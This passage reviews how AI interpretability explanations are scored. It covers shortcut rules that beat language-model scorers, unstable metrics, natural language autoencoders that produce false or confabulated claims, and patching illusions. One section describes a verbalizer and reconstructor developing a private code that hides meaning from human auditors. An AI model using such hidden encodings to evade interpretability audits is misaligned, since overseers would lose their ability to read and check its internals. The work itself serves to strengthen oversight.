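In the real data, active passages had an average of 1.9 marks and inactive ones 3.6. A rule given the number of marks in the inactive passages reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. That number is a considerable advantage, so Chen also tried a rule that doesn't use it and answers "yes" whenever a passage has fewer marks than the largest count in the run. The table compares both rules with the language models.

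| Fuzzing runs | Rule | Rule's score | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 500 latents | Knows the inactive passages' count | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2, 500 latents | Compares with the largest count | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2, 500 new latents | Compares with the largest count | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 latents | Knows the inactive passages' count | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 latents | Compares with the largest count | 0.837 | 0.794 |

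Chen thought of the second rule after seeing the first results, so it needed testing on new latents. The rule was fixed before that test and still beat the language models. On Gemma, its lead could easily be chance because there were only 27 runs.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them by running a version of the site's code. That code also shuffles the passages in a way that depends on the number of marks, and its order matched the stored one in all 2,030 runs that Chen checked. If the counts had been off by one, the order would have matched in only 18% of those runs, so we can be fairly confident about the reconstructed counts.

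A newer version of the pipeline has a different clue, because it always marks the same position in inactive passages and active passages rarely have a mark there. A rule that checks only this position scored 0.978.

### Clues in simulation tests

Simulation tests have no marks, but the way researchers select and cut passages can still reveal the answer. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation. In 91.3% of the active passages, the peak is on the ninth token, which is the middle one. A rule that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for all the others had an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

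OpenAI's simulation data for GPT-2 XL, published in 2023, mixes passages that activate a neuron strongly with random ones. Each neuron's file lists its five strongest passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for all other tokens gives a correlation of 0.227, higher than the 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it couldn't have used it. But the comparison shows that a scorer can exceed GPT-4's correlation without knowing which token in a passage activates the neuron.

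Chen separates this part of the score with an exact formula,

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{s\hat{s}} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-s)(1-\hat{s})}.$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between passage averages and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within passages. The share of the variance that lies between passages is $s$ for the true activations and $\hat{s}$ for the predictions. A scorer that predicted each passage's true average for every token in it would get a correlation of $\sqrt{s}$, which averaged 0.288 on OpenAI's data. Identifying the right passages from the label is a real achievement, but the pooled score doesn't show how much of the score comes from doing so.

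### Whether scorers used the clues

A clue in the data doesn't mean that language models took advantage of it. Chen tested this by giving each inactive passage the marks of an active one. The largest balanced accuracy that any rule can get from marks alone is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV}),$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between active and inactive passages in the probability of any set of mark patterns. Once the marks have the same distribution in both groups, TV is zero and no such rule can beat chance. The two best rules duly fell from 0.979 and 0.969 to about 0.5. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001 from 0.861.

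Llama's score therefore didn't come from the marks. Paulo and colleagues' finding that random labels score about 0.51 on fuzzing supports this, if their items contained similar clues. The case is less clear for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, though those passages may also have been harder to judge.

A model trained on data with these clues can learn them. Chen trained a small network to predict activations on Neuronpedia's passages. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the actual activations when it was given the labels and 0.438 when it wasn't, so most of its performance didn't require them.

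To see whether a scorer could pass a cleaner test, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random position, and added random windows. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Over 49 latents, its average correlation was 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 using labels shuffled between latents. The middle-token rule scored 0.003. Llama 3.1 8B also used the labels, scoring 0.194 with the real ones and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

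These are good results for automated scoring in general, although 0.331 is well below Jev's 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages. The centred peaks do not seem to explain the difference. When Chen varied window length and centring separately, shorter windows raised the score by 0.084 and centring lowered it very slightly.

Chen didn't show that published rankings are wrong. Jev's scores for the 49 latents had a rank correlation of 0.732 between the two sets of passages, compared with 0.512 between its Neuronpedia scores and those of the middle-token rule. By the criterion Chen had set beforehand, this was not evidence that the clues had harmed the ranking. It is weak evidence that they hadn't, because Chen also found no harm by that criterion after planting a clue in real data. The planted clue had barely changed the ranking, so nobody knows whether the test would detect a serious reordering.

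One published comparison between dictionaries gave a similarly limited result. Paulo and colleagues reported a fuzzing score 0.03 higher for a dictionary of 131,000 latents than for one of 16,000. When Chen reran the comparison, removing the mark clues changed the gap by only 0.004. But the smaller dictionary scored slightly higher in the rerun, by a difference within the margin of error, so the rerun didn't reproduce the original ranking.

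### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Even a scorer that applies every label perfectly can give a wrong label a high score if the scoring formula is poor. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall because it covers every picture that activates the neuron, while "dog" has perfect precision because it covers only pictures that activate it. The correct label is "pet", and a good measure should rank it above both.

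They turned this into two sanity checks. The missing-labels check randomly removes half of the cases the correct concept covers. The extra-labels check adds randomly chosen cases until the concept covers twice as many. They ran versions of these checks on real units in vision and language models and on idealized units. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably on more than 90% of units in every version of both checks.

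Five of the 18 measures passed. The table gives the share of real units on which the score fell for those five and some of the others. Intersection over union is the number of cases that both the label and the unit cover, divided by the number that at least one of them covers. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
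| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 88% | 60% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |

Metrics that can miss an overly broad label include balanced accuracy and AUROC, which are common in detection and fuzzing, and correlation on the mixture of strong and random passages in OpenAI's data. They can miss it mainly because most latents are rarely active.

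Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 1,000, and its label covers those passages and an equal number of others. Half of the passages the label covers don't activate the latent, so the label's F1 score is only 0.67. But its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, because it correctly excludes 998 of every 999 inactive passages. A test with 100 random inactive passages has about a 90% chance of including none of the extra ones, in which case the wrong label gets the same score as the right one.

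Paulo and colleagues recognise that a random inactive passage is unlikely to contain the word that activates a latent, so the test can't show whether the latent responds to the word everywhere or only in certain contexts. They suggest taking inactive passages from latents with similar directions, which would make the test much harder.

Oikarinen and colleagues present the checks as a minimum requirement, and a measure could pass both and still be a poor guide. But the measures that passed tended to be better at identifying the correct label for units with known functions. Correlation did best, and the version with strong and random inputs was among the worst.

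### Good scores for untrained networks

A label can also be correct and still give little information about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. In many settings, especially in the larger models, latents from the random networks got fuzzing scores close to those from the trained ones.

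In another version, Heap and colleagues replaced the vector for each token with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the scorer wasn't simply accepting every explanation. A random network with fixed token vectors gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent for that word, and a label that names the word will be accurate.

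The researchers measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across different tokens, to look for a difference that the scores had missed. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those latents represented more abstract concepts. In random models, latents in later layers still mostly responded to one or a few tokens. So the scorer was often right about the label. The false acceptance happens when a researcher takes the score as evidence that the latent reflects something the network learned.

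Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each latent's decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. They scored 200 latents by detection, using 50 active and 50 inactive passages for each. The average score was 0.88 for the restricted autoencoder and 0.90 for an ordinary one.

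This result is less damaging than it first appears, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that training chose, which is high in 2,304 dimensions. The encoder could also learn freely. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, a completely untrained autoencoder had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained one. The scores can be used to detect a dictionary that has learned nothing, but they are a poor measure of how much a dictionary has learned. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

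### How much the settings matter

If scores are to decide between two dictionaries, they also need to stay much the same when researchers change unimportant details of the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed four details separately in tests on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

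where the first variance is between latents and the second is between repeated scores for the same latent. They treat anything below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random choice of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
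| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable test overall and fuzzing the least, although fuzzing was the most stable when only the passages changed. Rewording a label without changing its meaning made fuzzing scores unstable. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring latents from one random choice of passages overlapped with the ten from another about as much as chance would predict. A researcher who picks the top latents for closer study may therefore be choosing almost at random.

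The four details together accounted for more variation than the type of autoencoder did. This comparison somewhat favours the details, because it compares the sum of their four variances with the variance from a single source. But one detail alone often accounted for more variation than the type of autoencoder. For simulation on Pythia, the choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Some of the variation between collections of text may also be genuine, because a latent for programming terms should behave differently on code and on encyclopedia articles. And the ICC can be low even with little noise if the latents are all about equally easy to explain.

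Averages are much steadier than scores for individual latents. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same dictionary five times and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. That is precise enough to detect a difference of about 0.016 between two dictionaries, but it wasn't enough to separate four similar versions of one type of autoencoder, which differed by no more than random variation in training.

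Repeating a test also can't reveal a clue that is present every time. As Chen points out, such a clue adds no variation, so a badly designed test could give perfectly stable scores. As an alternative, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes dispensing with the label and scoring a latent directly from the passages that activate it, for example by testing whether a scorer can spot a passage that doesn't activate it among several that do. This avoids errors by the explainer, but it measures whether the latent is coherent, not whether a particular label is right. Single-word latents from a random network would presumably still score well.

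### Comparing each score with a rule that ignores the label

Chen's remedy is to report every score beside the best score that any rule can get on the same items without using the label or the text. Researchers choose the rules in advance, such as counting marks or always predicting the middle token. If $S$ is the best rule's score, $e$ is the real explanation and $\tilde{e}$ is a shuffled one, the scorer $f$ has to satisfy

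$$\text{score}(f, e) > S \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{score}(f, \tilde{e}) \le S.$$

The first condition ensures that the scorer does better than it could with the clues alone. The second ensures that the improvement comes from this particular explanation, since a scorer that was just good at guessing which tokens activate latents would also do well with a shuffled explanation.

Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs fail the first condition (0.838 against 0.969), as does GPT-4's simulation of OpenAI's neurons (0.160 against 0.227). Jev's simulation on the random windows meets both conditions. But failing doesn't prove that a scorer ignored the explanation. Llama's fuzzing score was almost the same with and without the mark clues, and it would fail on the original items only because a rule could do better there.

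It is therefore better to remove the clues than to discard the scores. Chen recommends cutting passages at random positions, drawing the marks on inactive passages from the same distribution as those on active ones, and reporting the within-passage part of a simulation score separately. Researchers who recalculate activations also need to keep the token that marks the beginning of a text. Chen's recalculated activations had a median correlation with Neuronpedia's of 0.978 with the token and 0.082 without it.

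The baseline covers only the rules someone has thought to try. The shuffled control is easy to pass if the substitute label comes from an unrelated latent, since a label about football will fail on a latent for legal terms even if that latent's own label is far too broad. Taking the substitute from a latent with a similar direction would make the control stricter, and Paulo and colleagues cite evidence that many current labels can't distinguish such latents.

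## When an explanation is scored by rebuilding the activation from it

Tests in which a language model predicts where a latent is active depend on which passages researchers choose. The test for a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs only the explanation and the activation. One language model turns the activation into a short English explanation, and a second turns the explanation back into an activation. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the score.

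Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Anthropic has used it to audit new models before release, so it matters how much we can conclude from a good score.

### How the two models learn

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets an activation $h$ in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor, $R$, reads only $z$ and outputs an estimate of the activation. Training reduces the average of

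$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

with every activation scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest errors more likely. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

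Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that this objective does not require the explanation to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs, the explanations became garbled while the score rose. They get readable English by first training both models on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and later penalizing the verbalizer for drifting from that style.

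They claim that the explanations nevertheless become more informative during training and help with audits. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, often before anything in the prompt hinted at it. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. They also found that the explanations often get details wrong, such as naming a king who doesn't appear in a text about his dynasty. They recommend reading for recurring themes and checking any conclusion with other methods.

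### Why a false sentence can go unpunished

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying an activation from describing it. In their example, an explanation claims that an activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The first claim alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If replacing the second claim with a false one, that the model is guessing the reader's social class, left the reconstructor's output unchanged, the reconstruction error would also be unchanged, and training would not favor the true version.

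A false claim can improve the score. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text raised the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor recover the dynasty. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the activation, and that true claims do better mainly because they tend to be closer. The data fit this conclusion, though the trends were noisy and covered only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

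Training removes text that doesn't help rebuild the activation. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained a verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B to end every explanation with a call for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 rounds, presumably because explanations have a length limit and other words were more useful in that space.

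False text can still score well if it carries information about the activation. In a second experiment, Zhang and Turner asked Claude for starting summaries in which every statement was false. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one that started from ordinary summaries, but only 0.7% of its claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. The score may have stayed high partly because the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, still explained 67% of the variance.

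The 7.6% is down from 21% at the start of reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) also found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, in all three open models they trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate in their Claude NLAs, so the rise may not be universal. In four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. Some unsupported claims might still accurately describe what the model expected to come next.

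The same explanations were useful in other ways. A language model that saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether explanations also convey finer details. He gave a language model a true account of a conversation and eight close variants, each with one or two false details, and measured how far the explanation moved the model's ranking of them from uninformed (0%) to perfect (100%). The explanation moved the ranking 12% of the way for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, while the conversation itself moved it 92% to 100%. Explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. An auditor can therefore learn a good deal from the general meaning of an explanation but cannot rely on any particular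 sentence.

### An audit of individual claims

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much each claim contributes to the score. He rescaled the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction so that 0 is the level for mismatched pairs and 1 is perfect. Call the rescaled score $s(z)$. For each specific claim $c$, a language model wrote a copy of the explanation, $z_{\neg c}$, in which only that claim was changed to a false alternative. The claim's grounding is the resulting drop,

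$$\Delta(c) = s(z) - s(z_{\neg c}),$$

and a claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold.

The edits have to be small. One language model Dingeto tried often rewrote the surrounding text too, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The model he used for the audit made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

Explanations from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on average. Of 1,517 specific claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. Dingeto calls these percentages lower bounds because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control that added candidate topics to explanations and ranked the topics by score, the test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

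Small contributions can also add up. If 20 claims each contributed 0.015 to the score and their effects were additive, none would count as grounded, but together they would contribute 0.3. Masking all the content words cut the score from 0.84 to 0.04, while a paraphrase cut it only to 0.75, so the content of the explanations clearly matters as a whole. The audit therefore shows that the score is a very poor check on any one claim, but it doesn't show that 98% of the claims could be removed without lowering the score.

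The specific claims may contribute so little because the facts are hard to recover from the activation. Linear probes recovered specific facts with an accuracy only about 6% above chance, on a scale where 100% is perfect, compared with about 18% for the general topic. Dingeto infers that most of the facts are missing from the activation. They may instead be present but hard to read, since a linear probe can miss information and different prompts almost never give identical activations. Either way, if the reconstructor can't use a fact, the reconstruction score can't penalize the verbalizer for inventing one.

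### Private codes

A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together might also develop a language of their own. Suppose that the verbalizer writes "market" whenever the text is about a forest, and "forest" whenever it is about a market. If the reconstructor learns to swap the words back, every reconstruction is exactly as good as before. Denamganaï proves this in general. If $V$ is the verbalizer and $\sigma$ is any one-to-one relabelling of texts, then

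$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V.$$

A reconstruction score depends only on the combined map from the original activation to the rebuilt one, so it can't distinguish plain English from any such code. The proof shows that even a perfect score can't rule out a code, but it doesn't show that training produces one. The starting summaries and the penalty for drifting both push the explanations towards ordinary English.

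To see whether codes arise in practice, Dingeto trained small transformers on artificial stories with five details: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He read the activation after the first three details had appeared but before the last two, so it couldn't contain the activity or the ending. He then trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor in the usual way. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. She later juggles and finds a bead. The explanation scored 0.94:

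| Detail | Truth | Explanation | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly at all on the true word. "Paint" can't describe the activity because the model hadn't read that part yet, so the reconstructor must be using the word as a sign of something else. Dingeto found codes like this in all five standard runs, across two kinds of story.

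He detects these codes in two steps. The first is to compare grounding with truth, since a code consists of claims that are grounded but false. In the five runs, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 0.30 to 0.80 for the details that carried codes. This comparison isn't enough, because a claim that names the wrong king from the right dynasty would also be grounded and false, even without any private agreement.

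A further test replaces the reconstructor with an independent one that has never seen the verbalizer's output. This reconstructor could still use a claim that names the wrong king, but not a code in which "market" means forest. With it, the grounded share for details with codes fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

There is less sign of codes in full-sized NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence against the kind in Dingeto's stories, because a faithful paraphrase of "market" still refers to a market. Denamganaï's swap test checks for that kind more directly. He found private conventions in the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B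 but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B, and these conventions didn't explain why readers of either NLA struggled to reject false details.

### Changing the reward

Dingeto tried to improve on the reconstruction reward by rewarding the verbalizer for grounded clauses. The reward went up, but the share of grounded claims in the audit stayed at about 2%. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences.

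Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model to reward claims that the text supports and penalize those it contradicts. Using this reward throughout training made the explanations vague, whereas using it only for 50 extra rounds at the end made claims about the text substantially more accurate, with little harm on most other tests. But the text can't establish whether a model is trying to soften bad news, so this reward can't directly check the claims auditors most want to verify.

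Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. With activations of length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach for an explanation $z$ is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that lead to $z$. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. An explanation that narrows this to "left or right" is true and informative, but the average of the two is zero, just as it was for all four. The explanation earns nothing.

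In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and must remove the noise. The explanation "left or right" now helps, because it rules out "up" when the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right". The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, an open Swiss model, but most claims still lacked support. The explanations stayed about as useful.

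### Training the model to stay readable

Dingeto's own remedy, RECAP, leaves the NLA alone and trains the model under study. Researchers choose some content in advance and attach small linear classifiers, called heads, to one of the model's layers. The model and the heads then train together to minimize

$$L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\text{head}}(h(\theta), y).$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $L_{\text{head}}$ measures how badly the heads read the chosen content $y$ from the activation. $w$ sets how much $L_{\text{head}}$ counts. The model therefore has to keep the content in a form that a linear classifier can read. Because training could also produce an encoding that only those heads can read, Dingeto measured the results with new probes trained separately.

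RECAP worked almost perfectly on the artificial stories. New probes recovered the chosen details with 100% accuracy, newly trained verbalizers included them correctly in their explanations, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs. For the story about Mia, the explanation now included the forest and the compass, and changing either word lowered the score by about a third.

Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M with 64 common words as the chosen content, and the heads had to detect which of these words had occurred in the recent text. The prediction loss rose by about 0.01 nats, which means roughly 1% less probability for each correct token, on average. The 95% interval ran from −0.015 to 0.034 nats, so the true increase could be zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by between 0.14 and 0.20 nats.

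The explanations improved only partly. When a verbalizer named one of the words, it was right 44% to 46% of the time across three runs, compared with at most 6% without RECAP. In one of these runs, 78% of the words it named were grounded but only 44% were true, so at least a third were grounded and false. Larger reconstructors and a direct reward for truth didn't close the gap between what probes could read and what the verbalizer wrote.

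Probes benefited more from RECAP. Dingeto used one to check the verbalizer's claims, and its AUROC for telling true claims from false ones was 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. He also simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in an explanation with the false word that damages the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false word incurs, so the score was nearly useless for detecting false claims. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.95 with RECAP, but was at chance without it.

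This protection covers only the chosen words, and RECAP gave the probe no advantage on 64 others. The gain also faded when Dingeto removed the heads and trained the model further. Most of it disappeared within 250 steps, although using the heads in every tenth step preserved much of it. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, and altering the activations at the layer in question barely changed the model's behaviour.

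Dingeto, RECAP's sole author, tested it on toy networks and one 160-million-parameter model, mostly with one run per setting. RECAP also needs correct labels for the content it is meant to protect. Dingeto could get these automatically because they were facts about the text, which an auditor could check by reading it. For something like an intention to deceive, researchers would have to build labelled examples, and these could contain confounders, as with any probe.

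## When an intervention seems to confirm the explanation

A probe can find information in a model but can't show whether the model uses it, so researchers often change something inside the network and see whether the output changes. Most claims about mechanisms rest on these experiments, which can also support a wrong explanation or count against a right one.

### Three ways to intervene

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component by setting its output to zero or to an average value. If the behaviour breaks, the component probably mattered.

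Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then substitutes it for that component's activation when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to help recall where landmarks are.

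An interchange intervention uses the same kind of swap to test a specific algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) uses a task with four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The answer is "true" if both pairs match ($a = b$ and $c = d$) or if neither does. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Another copies $a$ into an intermediate variable and does everything else in one step. The two algorithms give the same answer for every input, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them.

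Next, we run the network on (1, 2, 2, 4), where neither pair matches and the answer is "true". We replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds the first intermediate variable with its value from (6, 6, 3, 5). If that part records whether $a = b$, the network should now answer "false", as it would if only the first pair matched. If it records $a$ itself, the network should still answer "true", as it would for (6, 2, 2, 4). The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

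These tests seem stronger than correlation because a quantity that the network ignores can't change the output, however closely it tracks the concept. But researchers first have to find the right part of the activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation of the activation space so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the effect that the algorithm predicts. With a single direction $v$, patching from input $A$ into input $B$ gives

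$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

### When a second pathway does the same work

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network in which ablation fails. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two units, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals $X$.

If a researcher switches off $A$, the output stays correct because $B$ still carries the signal, and vice versa. Ablating one unit at a time therefore wrongly suggests that neither matters. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the effect. Language models can behave similarly. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that other components sometimes compensate when researchers remove an important one, and named this the hydra effect.

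Redundancy can cause false acceptance too. Researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Here $A$ alone passes, as do $B$ alone and the two together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, and no reasonable preference for simplicity can break it because the two units are interchangeable.

An interchange intervention can distinguish these circuits. If the network runs with $X = 0$ but $A$ is given the value it has when $X = 1$, the output changes to 1. A circuit containing only $B$ would output 0, so this rules it out. The same swap for $B$ rules out the circuit containing only $A$. Setting $A$ to 0 when $X = 1$ leaves the output at 1. This also counts against the circuit containing only $A$, which would output 0, but on its own it would suggest that $A$ does nothing, just as ablation did. It's easy to see which swaps to try in this network,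 but in a large one the redundant pathways may depend on the context, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

### Waking a dormant pathway

An intervention can also create the effect it was meant to detect. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

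Only $h_3$ carries the signal. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while $h_2$ is connected but dormant, since it is always zero. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on $x = 1$ and patches in values from $x = 5$.

| Direction patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
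| Equal mix of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| $h_3$ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |

Patching along the mixed direction works perfectly, although patching either of its components alone has no effect. The disconnected unit supplies a difference between the two inputs, and the patch writes part of that difference into the dormant unit, where it changes the output. On ordinary inputs the output never depends on this direction, but the patch's success might lead a researcher to conclude that the network stores $x$ along it.

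A transformer has plenty of room for such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each MLP block has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the block's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John have gone to a store and the text continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in the seventh and eighth layers signal which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP block in the eighth layer seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name position in that block and another in the residual stream, which carries the signal to the later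 heads.

The first column of numbers in the table shows the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, more than 100% reverses it, and a negative number means the preference grew. For the MLP, "disconnected" means having no effect on the block's output. For the residual stream, it means not being read by the main name-picking heads.

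| What was patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The residual direction passes every comparison. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole block has no useful effect. Makelov and colleagues even found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They saw the same pattern when they patched facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in a larger version of GPT-2.

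### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS (and are not the team that studied group operations), reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the test can reject correct explanations. In the small network, the direction of $h_3$ also has a disconnected part. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the mixed direction, so the wrong direction does better on the test than the right one.

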